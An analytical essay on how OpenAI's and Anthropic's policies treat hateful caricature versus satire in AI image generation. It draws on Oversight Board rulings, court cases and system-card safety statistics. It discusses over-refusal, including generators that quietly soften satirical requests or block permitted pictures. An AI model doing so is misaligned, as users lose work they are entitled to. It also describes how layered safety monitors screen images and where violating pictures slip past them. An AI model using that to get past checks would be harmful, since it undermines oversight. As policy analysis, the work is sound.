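The policy governs what people do with Claude. Claude's own response also depends on the harm principles in Anthropic's constitution, so Claude may decline a drawing that the policy doesn't clearly forbid. Anthropic notes that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the policy.

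### The texts compared

| | OpenAI: Model Spec (October 2025) | OpenAI: image addendum (March 2025) | OpenAI: usage policies (November 2026) | Anthropic: usage policy (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of dehumanisation | Yes, in the hate rule | No, only "hateful" imagery | No | No, only "hateful behavior" |
| Mention of satire or caricature | Neither, in the rules on hate and abuse | Satire, as a benefit of allowing public figures | Neither | Satire, as an exception to the impersonation rule |
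| Migrants and political groups | Neither by name, but the list of traits is open-ended | Neither | Neither | Neither by name, but national origin and ethnicity are on the list |
| Role of intent | Not needed for the ban; endorsement rules out the educational exception | Praise or endorsement makes a hateful symbol unacceptable | Matters, because the rules concern uses | Matters, because most of the rules concern promoting or inciting something |
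| Need for deception | No | No | Only for some rules, such as those on likenesses | Only for some rules, such as those on disinformation |

The rules on hate apply whether or not an image deceives anyone, so a user can't escape them by pointing out that the rats are obviously fictional. None of the four texts mentions caricature, which is a surprising gap in rules for image generators, given how much hostile imagery of groups has been caricature.

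Migrants are the most important group that the lists leave uncertain. The White House's UFO animation was about people living in the United States illegally, who come from many countries and have no single ethnicity. Immigration status isn't the same as national origin, although giving the abducted figure a sombrero would clearly connect the two. OpenAI's "etc." could include migrants, but the text doesn't require that reading. Two careful employees applying either company's rule could reach opposite conclusions about the animation.

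Political groups have even less protection. A drawing of one party's voters as rats in a granary would be about as dehumanising as Request A, but party membership appears on neither list. OpenAI's usage policies might still forbid the drawing as political campaigning, but they would then also forbid a flattering picture of the same voters.

Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions in contracts with governments if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to its usage policies. Neither company gives hostile imagery as an example of something it would approve. OpenAI's exceptions apply to its usage policies, so they wouldn't by themselves lift the Model Spec's ban on hateful content. However, a government published the UFO animation, and a government customer's agreement may include terms beyond the public ones.

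### What the texts imply for the six requests

The verdicts below follow from the wording and may differ from what ChatGPT or Claude would actually do.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A: rats in G's religious dress | Forbids it | Probably forbids it |
| B: head of government as a pig | Allows it in most cases | Unclear |
| C: cartoon mocking a doctrine | Unclear, because the texts conflict | Probably allows it |
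| D: museum panel with a 1930s poster | Allows it with the critical caption | Probably allows it |
| E: fake photograph of an attack | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| F: teasing cartoon by a member of G | Unclear | Probably allows it |

OpenAI's hate rule covers the drawing in Request A even if the user never mentions the page urging G's removal, because the rats demean a religious group. Anthropic's policy applies mainly because of the page, since urging the removal of a religious group promotes discrimination and the drawing would support that. If the user asked for the same picture without giving a reason, the policy would be much less decisive, and the decision would depend more on Claude's judgment.

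An assistant that refuses a request can still offer an alternative. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the approved reply is an advertisement without the exclusion. The equivalent here is a picture of ordinary rats in a granary. This isn't perfectly safe, because the user could still put G's name underneath, but they could do that with any picture of rats.

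Request B, an insulting cartoon of one politician, falls under OpenAI's rule on abuse, which an explicit request can override. OpenAI might still refuse it if the leader has opted out, if that option still exists, or if the user wants the picture for an election campaign, which OpenAI's usage policies forbid. Under Anthropic's policy, the answer depends on whether the ban on humiliating individuals really extends to heads of government.

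The leader's identity could also change the answer. Pigs are unclean animals in Judaism and Islam, and antisemites have used them to degrade Jews for centuries. Drawing a Christian or atheist leader as a pig at a trough is a stock way to depict greed, but the same drawing of a Jewish or Muslim leader may insult a whole religious group, much as the picture of the Obamas as apes insulted Black people. OpenAI's rules allow for this, because permission to insult an individual doesn't override the ban on hateful content. But they include no guidance on how an assistant should tell the two meanings apart, and a refusal might baffle a user with no hostile motive.

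The Model Spec seems to allow the cartoon in Request C. OpenAI approves a paragraph condemning conversion therapy because it criticises a practice and doesn't condemn any religion or group. When the assistant declines to argue for putting Christians in camps, it offers to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life.

The system card for Images 2.5 suggests the opposite. In a footnote on its test results, OpenAI lists "religious satire" among the categories of image "that should be protected against", along with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Taken literally, this means that ChatGPT should refuse Request C. The phrase may be shorthand for satire that attacks believers, but the card doesn't set out the policy behind the tests. It is strange to leave this in a footnote, because mocking religious authority is one of the oldest uses of satire, and OpenAI had named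 satirical speech as a benefit of image generation 18 months earlier.

Anthropic has no rule against ridiculing a doctrine. Its policy would apply to a cartoon that promoted discrimination against the doctrine's followers, or perhaps to one that humiliated a particular member of the clergy.

**Request D** fits OpenAI's educational exception most directly. The museum's critical caption serves the same purpose as the explanation that accompanies the "parasites" leaflet. If the museum uploads a scan of the poster, another exception also applies. OpenAI lets the assistant translate, format or otherwise transform sensitive material that a user provides, on the reasoning that the user already has it and little extra harm can follow. The assistant must not add hateful material of its own, so this exception wouldn't allow it to invent a second poster to match. Anthropic's rule on hate has no educational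 exception, but it probably doesn't need one, since a museum that exhibits propaganda critically isn't promoting it.

**Request E.** Both companies forbid the fake photograph because it deceives people and because it is hostile to a religious group. Adding an "AI-generated" label would address only the deception, so they would still forbid it.

OpenAI's text is least helpful on Request F. Because the hate rule is at root level, a member of G can't waive it on behalf of the group. The professor who asked for a roast was the only target and was teased about height and hair, whereas this cartoon teases everyone in G about something connected with their religion. On a strict reading, the assistant should refuse if the joke is any kind of insult. On a more relaxed reading, the rule doesn't apply, because a gentle joke about G's endless holiday dinners doesn't demean anyone. The addendum is permissive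 about self-deprecating humour, which favours the relaxed reading.

It is also unclear whether the assistant should rely on the user's claim to belong to G. In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to question users to decide whether to refuse. If the same approach applies to hateful content, the assistant should take the user's word. That would be harmless with a joke about dinners, because the picture would be mild whoever asked for it. With a crueller joke, anyone could get the picture by claiming to belong to G, so the assistant can't give the claim much weight.

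## How satire and caricature have been judged by courts and platform reviewers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules don't explain how to tell hateful caricature from satire, but people who review social media posts have had to make that distinction. The most detailed published reasoning comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. The Board applies Meta's rules for posts, which are separate from any rules for Meta's image generator.

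### The rats of Knin

The closest case to Request A is the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon*. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers posted a two-minute re-edit of Disney's "The Pied Piper" that changed the town of Hamelin to Knin, a Croatian city that was the capital of a breakaway Serb territory during the war of the 1990s. Rats who want a "pure rat country" torment the townspeople until a piper leads them into a tractor and they disappear forever. The narrator never mentions Serbs, but local viewers knew the rats represented them because some of the Serbs who fled when Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 left on tractors.

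Users reported the video 397 times. Croatian-speaking human reviewers assessed it about 40 times and found each time that it broke no rule. After the Board took up the case, Meta decided that the video violated the spirit of its hate speech policy, and later that it also violated the letter. The Board agreed that the video violated the policy, and also found that it contained a veiled threat because it celebrated a real and violent expulsion.

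The reviewers presumably understood what the tractor meant. According to the Board, they thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats, and Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy without evaluating intent. An assistant that knew Balkan history well could make the same mistake if its instructions covered only requests that name the group.

The fairy-tale style didn't help the video's case. The Board thought cartoon videos could be particularly harmful because they are so engaging, though it cited no research for this.

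### Two pictures from the 2024 riots

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) concerns three Facebook posts from the summer of 2024. A teenager had murdered three girls in Southport, and false rumours described the killer as a Muslim asylum seeker. One post was a written call to smash mosques. The other two had pictures that were probably AI-generated:

- A giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chases smaller Muslim men. Text on the picture gives a time and place to gather in Newcastle.
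- Four bearded Muslim men, one with a knife, chase a crying blond toddler past the Houses of Parliament while a plane flies towards Big Ben.

Meta's automated systems left all three posts up, and nobody at Meta looked at them until the Board selected the cases. Meta then removed the written post but defended both pictures. It argued that the picture of the giant contained no threat or clear target. It also argued that the four men in the other picture represented the rumoured killer, so that picture accused particular people and not Muslims in general.

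The Board ordered Meta to remove both. It found that the giant, the meeting place and a hashtag that people had used to organise earlier riots together made a clear call to violence. The other picture differed from the rumour in almost every respect, showing four men instead of one, a boy instead of three girls, and London instead of Southport. The Board concluded that it presented Muslims as a whole as a threat to Britain.

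The Board said that whether AI made a picture doesn't affect whether it breaks the rules. It was more worried that AI would make such pictures common. It also criticised Meta's guidance to reviewers as too formulaic. Meta had written the guidance mainly for text, and reviewers who looked for single forbidden elements could miss what the whole picture conveyed.

### Who the joke is on

In the *“Two buttons” meme* case, the Oversight Board thought Facebook should have kept up a cartoon of a sweating figure, with a Turkish flag for a face, who has to choose between two buttons. One is labeled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Facebook removed the cartoon because the second label called Armenians terrorists, and argued that the figure might be condemning or embracing the statements.

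A majority of the Board ordered Facebook to restore the cartoon. People usually use this meme to point out a contradiction, and the flag attributed both statements to the Turkish government. The majority therefore read the cartoon as an attack on genocide denial, in support of Armenians. A minority thought the user's intent was unclear. They accepted that satire is often ambiguous, but held that its target should be clear.

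The case also revealed that Facebook had an unpublished exception for satire. The company had dropped a broader exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020, saying it couldn't define "funny" in a way that worked for moderation at scale. The satire exception covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions". Yet Meta (2021) said publicly that it didn't allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". The Board told the company to publish the exception.

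Meta later published a narrower version. It allows otherwise forbidden content only if the satire mocks the offensive elements themselves, or attributes them to someone else in order to mock or criticise them.

The narrower definition is a big improvement. The unpublished one could nearly cover Request A, since someone who wants G gone would say that the drawing uses exaggeration to criticise people. The narrower one excludes the drawing because the user is endorsing the idea that G's members are rats. The exception should still cover a drawing of a politician looking at a family from G through spectacles with rats painted on the lenses. That picture would also combine G with vermin, but it would mock the politician's view of the family.

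The majority also worried that satire would lose its effect if people had to declare their intent. This is less of a problem for an assistant, because a user can explain the joke in the request without putting the explanation in the picture, though users can lie about their intent.

### A fake councillor and a laughing devil

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) shows how hard it can be to identify the target. A realistic video posted in November 2025 seemed to show a Labour councillor in Scotland welcoming refugees even if they rape women. Meta left it up without an AI label. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta considered it satirical and unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) adds that the company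 took the words to be about some refugees, not all or most.

In September 2026, a majority of the Board ruled that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed views and deserved the protection given to political speech. The majority supported removing this realistic fake under a harm rule, and would have settled for a "High Risk AI" label if deception had been the only problem.

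The minority's argument has some basis, since the two-buttons cartoon also puts hateful words in an opponent's mouth. But a viewer can laugh at the sweating figure without believing anything bad about Armenians, while the joke about the councillor works only if the viewer accepts that refugees are a sexual threat that the councillor is foolish enough to excuse.

On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases.

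The ruling on a more obviously fictional picture is less useful. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* describes a man in a kippah laughing with a red, horned devil. The caption accused Jews of enabling every evil force and of blackmailing politicians. Meta left the post up, then removed it after the Board asked about it. The explanation in Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) relies on the blackmail claim in the caption, so it is unclear whether Meta would have removed the picture without those words.

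The Board has published similar short decisions on other posts that Meta first left up. The Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024) concerned a caricature of a Jewish man holding a music box labeled "media", and its *Fictional Assault on Gay Couple* (2024) concerned an invented attack with a caption calling for violence. Meta also made the opposite mistake when it removed, then restored, a film poster for *Dumb and Dumber* with the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz (Oversight Board, 2024). That picture insults two politicians, much like the pig in Request B. The Board chooses which appeals to hear, so its cases can't show which mistake is more common.

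### Meta's changes in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". *Hateful Conduct* defines the term as direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", which could permit the mockery of a doctrine in Request C. It also protects migrants and refugees by name, though only from the most severe attacks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists don't mention either group.

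The rewrite loosened several rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta now allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, but still forbids blackface and Holocaust denial. According to Futurism, Meta also deleted a ban on comparing people to inanimate objects. The ban on animal comparisons seems to have survived in some form. In February 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts with emojis. CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors online antisemitism, says the case involved monkey emojis aimed at Black people and that the Board found that the posts violated the revised policy.

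Meta also changed its private guidance for reviewers. The Oversight Board reports that they may no longer remove a post for saying what a group *does*, only for saying what it *is*. Someone can write that members of a group "kill" but not that they are "killers". The Board found this confusing even for text, and a picture has no grammar to show which is meant. The picture of four men chasing the toddler could be read either way. The Board found that it violated the new rules too, but a reviewer who followed the guidance closely might decide otherwise.

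Meta also deleted part of its explanation of why it bans hate speech. It still argues that people speak more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. But *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) points out that the new section no longer mentions intimidation, exclusion, or offline violence. When Meta first agreed to remove the Knin cartoon, it appealed to the spirit of the policy, which it draws from this section. Now that the section explains less, Meta may have less to rely on when a hostile picture doesn't fit the policy's wording.

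### The Rabat factors

The Board often uses six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action to decide whether removing a post is justified. The plan, a United Nations document published in 2013, was meant to help governments decide when hateful speech is serious enough to count as incitement. The factors are the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spreads, and the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might happen.

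The Oversight Board weighs these factors together and doesn't require all of them. The picture of the giant had fewer than 1,000 views, but the riots made even a small audience dangerous. The Knin video had over 380,000 views, and the Board didn't expect it to cause imminent harm but still ordered its removal, because a company deleting a post can use a lower threshold than a government imposing criminal penalties.

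The table applies the factors to Request A and compares what a platform reviewer and an assistant could know about each.

| Factor | Request A | Reviewer of a published post | Assistant before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Unknown, but worse if people are already attacking G | Can look at current events and local history | May not know the country or the latest news |
| Speaker | An unnamed user | Can check the account and its past posts | Often knows only what the user has typed |
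| Intent | To support a page urging G's removal | Infers it from the caption and account | Knows the stated purpose, if there is one |
| Content and form | Rats in G's religious dress, in a storybook style | Sees the picture with its caption | Sees the request and perhaps the picture, but not a caption added later |
| Extent | None yet | Can count views and shares | Can't know |
| Likelihood of harm | Unknown, and probably low for one picture in peaceful times | Can estimate it from the other factors and from comments | Can only guess |

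Content and intent count strongly against Request A, while the other four factors are mostly unknown. This probably wouldn't justify a criminal conviction under the Rabat test. But if the drawing appeared on Facebook, the Board would very likely order its removal. In the Knin case, the Board said it would have reached a similar conclusion about any content that targeted an ethnic group in this way, especially in a region with a recent history of ethnic conflict.

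### Courts in the United States and Europe

American law gives hostile caricature much more protection. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury had found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact but had still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures can't win such damages over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It also rejected "outrageousness" as a test, because jurors could use it to punish views they disliked.

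The parody was therefore protected because it was overtly fictional. The case was about one famous man, but groups have little more protection from such speech. The Court upheld a conviction for a racist leaflet in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952) and has never formally overruled it, but later cases have left it with little force. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. A drawing of rats on a web page would almost certainly be legal.

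In *Leroy v. France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had not violated a cartoonist's right to free expression when its courts fined him €1,500 for complicity in condoning terrorism. Denis Leroy had drawn the attack on the World Trade Center for a Basque weekly, which published the cartoon two days after the attack with a caption that parodied an advertising slogan: "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it." Leroy argued that the cartoon expressed anti-Americanism through satire, but in the Court's view the caption approved of the violence. The Court also considered the timing, the tense politics of the Basque region and the modest size of the fine.

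So a French cartoonist could be fined for a drawing that an American court would almost certainly have protected. But *Leroy* is about praising an attack, not demeaning a group, so it is only a rough guide to how the European Court would treat the rat imagery.

Neither court's ruling determines what a private developer's assistant must draw. The First Amendment restricts the American government, so a company can refuse to make lawful pictures without violating it. A picture's legality is a good reason not to prosecute the person who drew it, but a much weaker reason for someone else to help draw it.

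### What an assistant can learn from these cases

The cases suggest that an assistant should give more weight to whom a picture attacks than to whether it is a cartoon or contains an offensive phrase. An implied reference to a group should also count if ordinary viewers would understand it. An assistant can apply both principles before a picture is published.

Much of the Board's other evidence isn't available at that stage. Comments on the Knin video confirmed that viewers recognised the Serbs. Someone who asked for the giant might not mention the meeting in Newcastle, and the caption about blackmail could come after the picture of the devil. An assistant may therefore have to decide about a picture before the worst part is added. If it refuses every picture that a caption could make hateful, it will refuse almost everything, because a caption can make even a photograph of a family having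 lunch hateful.

An assistant has one advantage over a reviewer because users may tell it what they want a picture for. The user in Request A states a purpose that a reviewer would have to infer. A stated hostile purpose is good evidence against a request. But users who learn that stating one leads to a refusal can leave it out next time, so its absence is poor evidence that a request is acceptable.

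An assistant's refusal is also usually a smaller restriction than a reviewer's removal of a post, so it needs less justification. Removal suppresses something a person has already said, while a user whose request for the rats is declined can still draw them or ask someone else. The developer is also more involved in the result than a platform is. The UN's principles for businesses, which the Oversight Board applies to Meta, ask companies to avoid contributing to harm through their own activities, and separately to try to prevent harm directly linked to their products. Facebook hosted the Knin video, but an assistant that fulfilled Request A would have helped to make the drawing.

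An assistant's mistakes are harder to discover, though. The failure in the Knin case became known because hundreds of people saw the video and complained, and users appealed to a body that publishes its reasons. If an assistant wrongly refuses to draw the politician with the rat-painted spectacles, only the user knows and can complain, and they may simply give up on the joke.

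## How image requests are screened and what gets through

Users who give up after a joke image is refused leave no public record, so most of what outsiders know about screening comes from the developers. OpenAI publishes system cards for its image generators that describe the checks and their test results. In those tests, very few pictures that break OpenAI's rule on hate reached a user. The cards contain much less information about whether the checks stop the right pictures, and almost none about how often they stop permitted ones.

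### Request A on its way through ChatGPT

Suppose a user types Request A into ChatGPT and mentions the page urging G's removal. In the process OpenAI describes for Images 2.5, released in September 2026, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy, before the image generator receives anything. The stated purpose is most useful at this step because the check includes the user's own words, and ChatGPT would probably refuse here.

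If the request gets through, a second model monitors all the text and pictures sent to the image generator. It considers an uploaded picture together with the instruction for editing it, because "give them all rat heads" is harmless when applied to a photograph of a costume party but hostile when applied to an otherwise harmless photograph of worshippers leaving a service.

The generator then draws the picture, and the monitor inspects the result before the user sees it. This last check can catch something the user never typed. Someone might ask for "greedy rats" and get rats in skullcaps, because the generator learned from pictures that showed the two together.

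OpenAI now describes the monitor as trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies. In April it mentioned only the policies. Intent matters for requests such as the museum's in Request D, but if ChatGPT passed on the description of the drawing without the user's reason for wanting it, the monitor would have to infer that reason.

These checks can't cover what happens after the user downloads the picture, so OpenAI doesn't see a caption added later or the page where the picture appears. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card, the checks for its video generator also covered comments and audio transcripts.

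A monitor that reasons from a written policy can still perform worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes a published model of this kind. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI sometimes uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model will assess. Anything those classifiers overlook may never reach the reasoning model.

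The checks also stop pictures that seem harmless. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that a request for two goth women hosting a television aerobics class was blocked, and says that ChatGPT always accepts such requests. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". One complaint doesn't show how common this is. If developers get similar messages when a request is blocked for hate, they could record which requests the checks block and at what stage.

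### How the checks overlap

The April card for Images 2.0 shows how much each check contributes. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules in any category, including sex and violence as well as hate. It then worked out which of the resulting pictures each check would have caught. An automated grader judged that 685 pictures broke the rules. The published totals imply this breakdown:

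| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 |

The image check caught 598 pictures and the prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check missed. Another 27 got past both. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, about 20 would have got past both, so a picture that gets past one check may be slightly more likely to get past the other.

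Those 27 pictures were 0.9% of all the attempts but 3.9% of the pictures that broke the rules. In the generator's slower "thinking" mode, the checks missed a larger share of the violating pictures, 12.5%. Yet only 0.8% of attempts ended with a violating picture getting through, because this mode produced far fewer of them. OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture.

### The results for hate

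In September OpenAI reported separate results for hate. It compared the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on prompts designed to produce hateful pictures.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 89.5% | 10.1% | 0.36% |
| Images 2.0 | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% |

The card doesn't give the number of hate prompts, but the smallest number that reproduces all nine percentages is 555, with each model showing two violating pictures. For Sunburst, that would mean 487 safe pictures, 66 blocked and 2 violating pictures shown. This is an inference, and other combinations also fit, such as two violating pictures from 562 prompts or three from 832.

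If the 0.36% failure rate comes from 2 failures in 555 prompts, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Three models with the same 0.36% rate could therefore differ quite a lot in how often they fail. The interval also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of hateful requests, but OpenAI wrote them to be difficult and warns that the results don't represent ordinary use.

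The change is clearer in the other two columns. Assuming there were 555 prompts, Sunburst blocked about 28 fewer than Images 2.0 and gave a safe picture for those instead. The difference was statistically significant in OpenAI's paired test. It could mean that the newer model is better at finding a harmless version of a hostile request, or that its hostile pictures are subtler and the grader passes more of them.

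OpenAI has since replaced this version with Images 2.6, released on 4 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the new model, so the September figures describe the previous model's safeguards.

### What the grader can't settle

An automated grader produced these figures by applying OpenAI's own policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be wrong. For the April test, OpenAI ran the grader ten times on each picture and used the consensus. This should remove some random mistakes, but not those that all ten runs share, just as Meta's reviewers kept making the same mistake about the Knin cartoon.

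Even a grader that applied the policy perfectly could show only whether the system follows it. For example, if OpenAI's list of protected traits doesn't include immigration status, such a grader would pass the White House's UFO animation, and the safety figures would improve.

The same problem arises when a policy forbids pictures for bad reasons. The religious satire in OpenAI's footnote belongs to a category called "Other", which also includes attempts to get around the safeguards. Sunburst gave a safe picture for 74.5% of the prompts in this category, had 23.9% blocked and showed a violating picture for 1.64%. If the prompts included anything like Request C, the cartoon about a doctrine and its clergy, blocking it counted as a success and drawing it as a failure. Someone who thinks assistants should draw Request C would count those results the other way round.

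The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also give no figure for over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy permits. A generator that refused every request would score perfectly on how few violating pictures it showed. OpenAI measured both over-refusal and unsafe output when it launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, so omitting the over-refusal figure is a step backwards.

An assistant could also over-refuse by softening an image instead of declining to make it. If the user in Request C asks for a bishop selling tickets to heaven and gets a friendly bishop at a table, the assistant has removed the satire without telling anyone. OpenAI's table would record this as a safe picture. The same softening would be welcome for Request A.

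### Tests by outsiders

Outside groups have found much higher rates of failure, mostly with different generators. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 antisemitic and otherwise hateful prompts on four video generators: Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 1 and Sora 2, and Hedra's Character-3. ADL (2025) reported in October that the tools produced videos at least 40% of the time.

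Fifty prompts are enough to show a serious problem, but they leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for any one tool with a rate near 40%. The difficulty of the prompts matters too. JNS's *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says* quotes the ADL's Kelley as saying that some were "more esoteric or coded", while others drew on very old antisemitic themes. Missing a new extremist phrase is easier to excuse, as a gap in the tool's knowledge, than failing to recognise a blood libel.

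The ADL's 40% and OpenAI's 0.36% don't show that image generators are a hundred times safer than video generators. The ADL's headline figure counts videos produced in response to hateful prompts. Sunburst produced a picture for about 88% of OpenAI's hate prompts, and OpenAI's grader rated nearly all of those pictures safe. A fair comparison would require the same prompts and the same judge, preferably one that neither organisation had chosen.

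*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, on the same general safety benchmark. Nano Banana Pro's results were safe 52% of the time, compared with 40% for Seedream. Both did especially badly on violent and disturbing content. These percentages cover many kinds of harm, so they don't show how often either generator produces hateful images.

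The two generators failed in different ways. *A Safety Report* describes Nano Banana Pro as quietly changing prompts to make the picture safer, while Seedream tended either to block a request or to produce something highly toxic. A satirist using Seedream at least knows when it has refused, but one using Nano Banana Pro may not know whether the joke is missing because of a safety measure or because the generator misinterpreted the prompt.

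### What reaches social media

A lot of AI-generated hate still reaches the public. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) examines 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026, almost all from June 2025 onwards. Together they had more than 30 million views and 2.8 million interactions, an average of nearly 100,000 views a post, though a few popular posts may account for much of the total. PPC Land's *AI-generated antisemitism hit 30 million views as platforms fall behind* (2026) names OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and X's Grok among the tools involved.

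About a third of the posts showed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money. About another fifth were about the Holocaust, and a similar share contained violent rhetoric tied to events such as Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. The collection includes songs as well as pictures and videos, and CyberWell didn't sort the posts by whether viewers could tell that a scene was invented.

Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts, but the rate varied from 88.2% on TikTok and 67% on Meta's platforms to 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X. The posts that stayed up were usually implicit. They relied on humour, stereotypes or coded language, or had a tag such as "#satire" or "for educational purposes". Posts about the Holocaust often mocked it without directly denying it. A satire or educational tag is a weak defence, since anyone can add one and it doesn't change whom the picture attacks.

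This pattern suggests that the storybook style of Request A would help the image stay online, because platforms were better at removing open calls for violence and the drawing of the granary contains none. Removal can also come too late. CyberWell notes that posts inciting violence often drew hundreds of thousands or even millions of views before platforms removed them.

The 307 posts are a biased sample. CyberWell, a campaign group, found them by searching for keywords, so posts without those words were less likely to be included. Its analysts then decided which were antisemitic, using a working definition whose examples about Israel are disputed. The sample therefore can't show what share of AI-made pictures are hateful, or how many hateful requests the generators refused.

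The removal rates need similar caution. CyberWell is a trusted flagger for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, meaning these companies accept its reports through a special arrangement. If it reported the posts in this collection, its reports may have led to some of the removals, and hateful posts it doesn't report may stay up longer. It lists no such arrangement with X, which could partly explain X's low rate but not YouTube's. CyberWell warns that the overall rate is probably higher than usual because the sample had fewer posts from X and more violent content, which platforms remove more readily.

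### Rare requests among billions

If companies responded to those 30 million views by making their generators' checks stricter, even a small rate of false alarms would affect far more permitted pictures than hateful ones, because hateful requests are probably rare among all the pictures people make.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. Suppose one request in 100,000, or 40,000 a week, is like Request A. Suppose also that a checker catches 95% of these requests and wrongly flags 1% of all others. All three rates are invented, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.

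The checker would stop 38,000 hateful requests (type A) and let 2,000 through. It would also stop about 40 million permitted requests, or roughly 1,050 for each hateful one it stopped. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of pictures. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* put the total at more than 3 billion a week. At the same rates, the checker would have stopped 28,500 hateful requests and about 30 million permitted ones.

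The general formula for the share of flagged requests that really are of type A is:

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of requests that are type A, c is the share of type A requests that the checker catches, and f is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. If p is 0.00001, at least half of the flagged requests will be type A only if the checker wrongly flags no more than about one in 105,000 permitted requests.

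A second check on only what the first one flagged would help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the false alarms from 40 million to 400,000 and lose fewer than 2,000 of the correct catches. But the mistakes would probably be related, since if one model wrongly flags a museum panel as propaganda, another is likely to do the same.

The 1% figure is also unrealistic because it spreads the false alarms evenly across images. A reasonably accurate checker would not flag a birthday invitation or a picture of someone's dog as religious hatred. Suppose instead that one image in 1,000 shows a religious or ethnic group in a critical, humorous or historical way, and that the checker wrongly flags a tenth of those and nothing else.

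| Invented checker | Type A stopped | Permitted pictures stopped | Permitted pictures stopped for each type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, errors spread evenly | 38,000 | 40 million | About 1,050 |
| Two checks with unrelated errors | 36,100 | 400,000 | About 11 |
| One check, errors only on sensitive pictures | 38,000 | 400,000 | About 11 |

The last row seems closest to how a good checker would behave. Although 99.99% of all permitted requests succeed, one in ten museum panels, satirical cartoons and jokes by members of G would fail, and their makers would reasonably think the system was broken. An over-refusal rate for all requests would not show this, so a developer would need to publish a separate rate for pictures that resemble hate.

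In November 2026, OpenAI published figures of this kind for a different problem, in a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card reports the trade-off between *precision*, the share of flagged images that show abuse, and *recall*, the share of abuse images the classifier flags. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised this disclosure as rare in the field.

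The card also breaks the results down by race. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. OpenAI's figures for hateful pictures are averages across all groups, so they would not show whether the system reliably recognises Jews drawn as rats but often misses the same drawing of Roma or Tutsis.

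## Writing a rule that different judges would apply alike

Testing whether a system recognises the same hateful drawing whether it targets Jews, Roma or Tutsis first requires a definition of a hateful drawing that different people would apply the same way. The phrase "designed to build hostile associations with a group" describes Request A well, but a ban worded that way would be a poor rule, because one reviewer might take "designed" to refer to what the user wants and another to what the picture does. They would then reach different verdicts without being able to see why.

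### Five smaller questions

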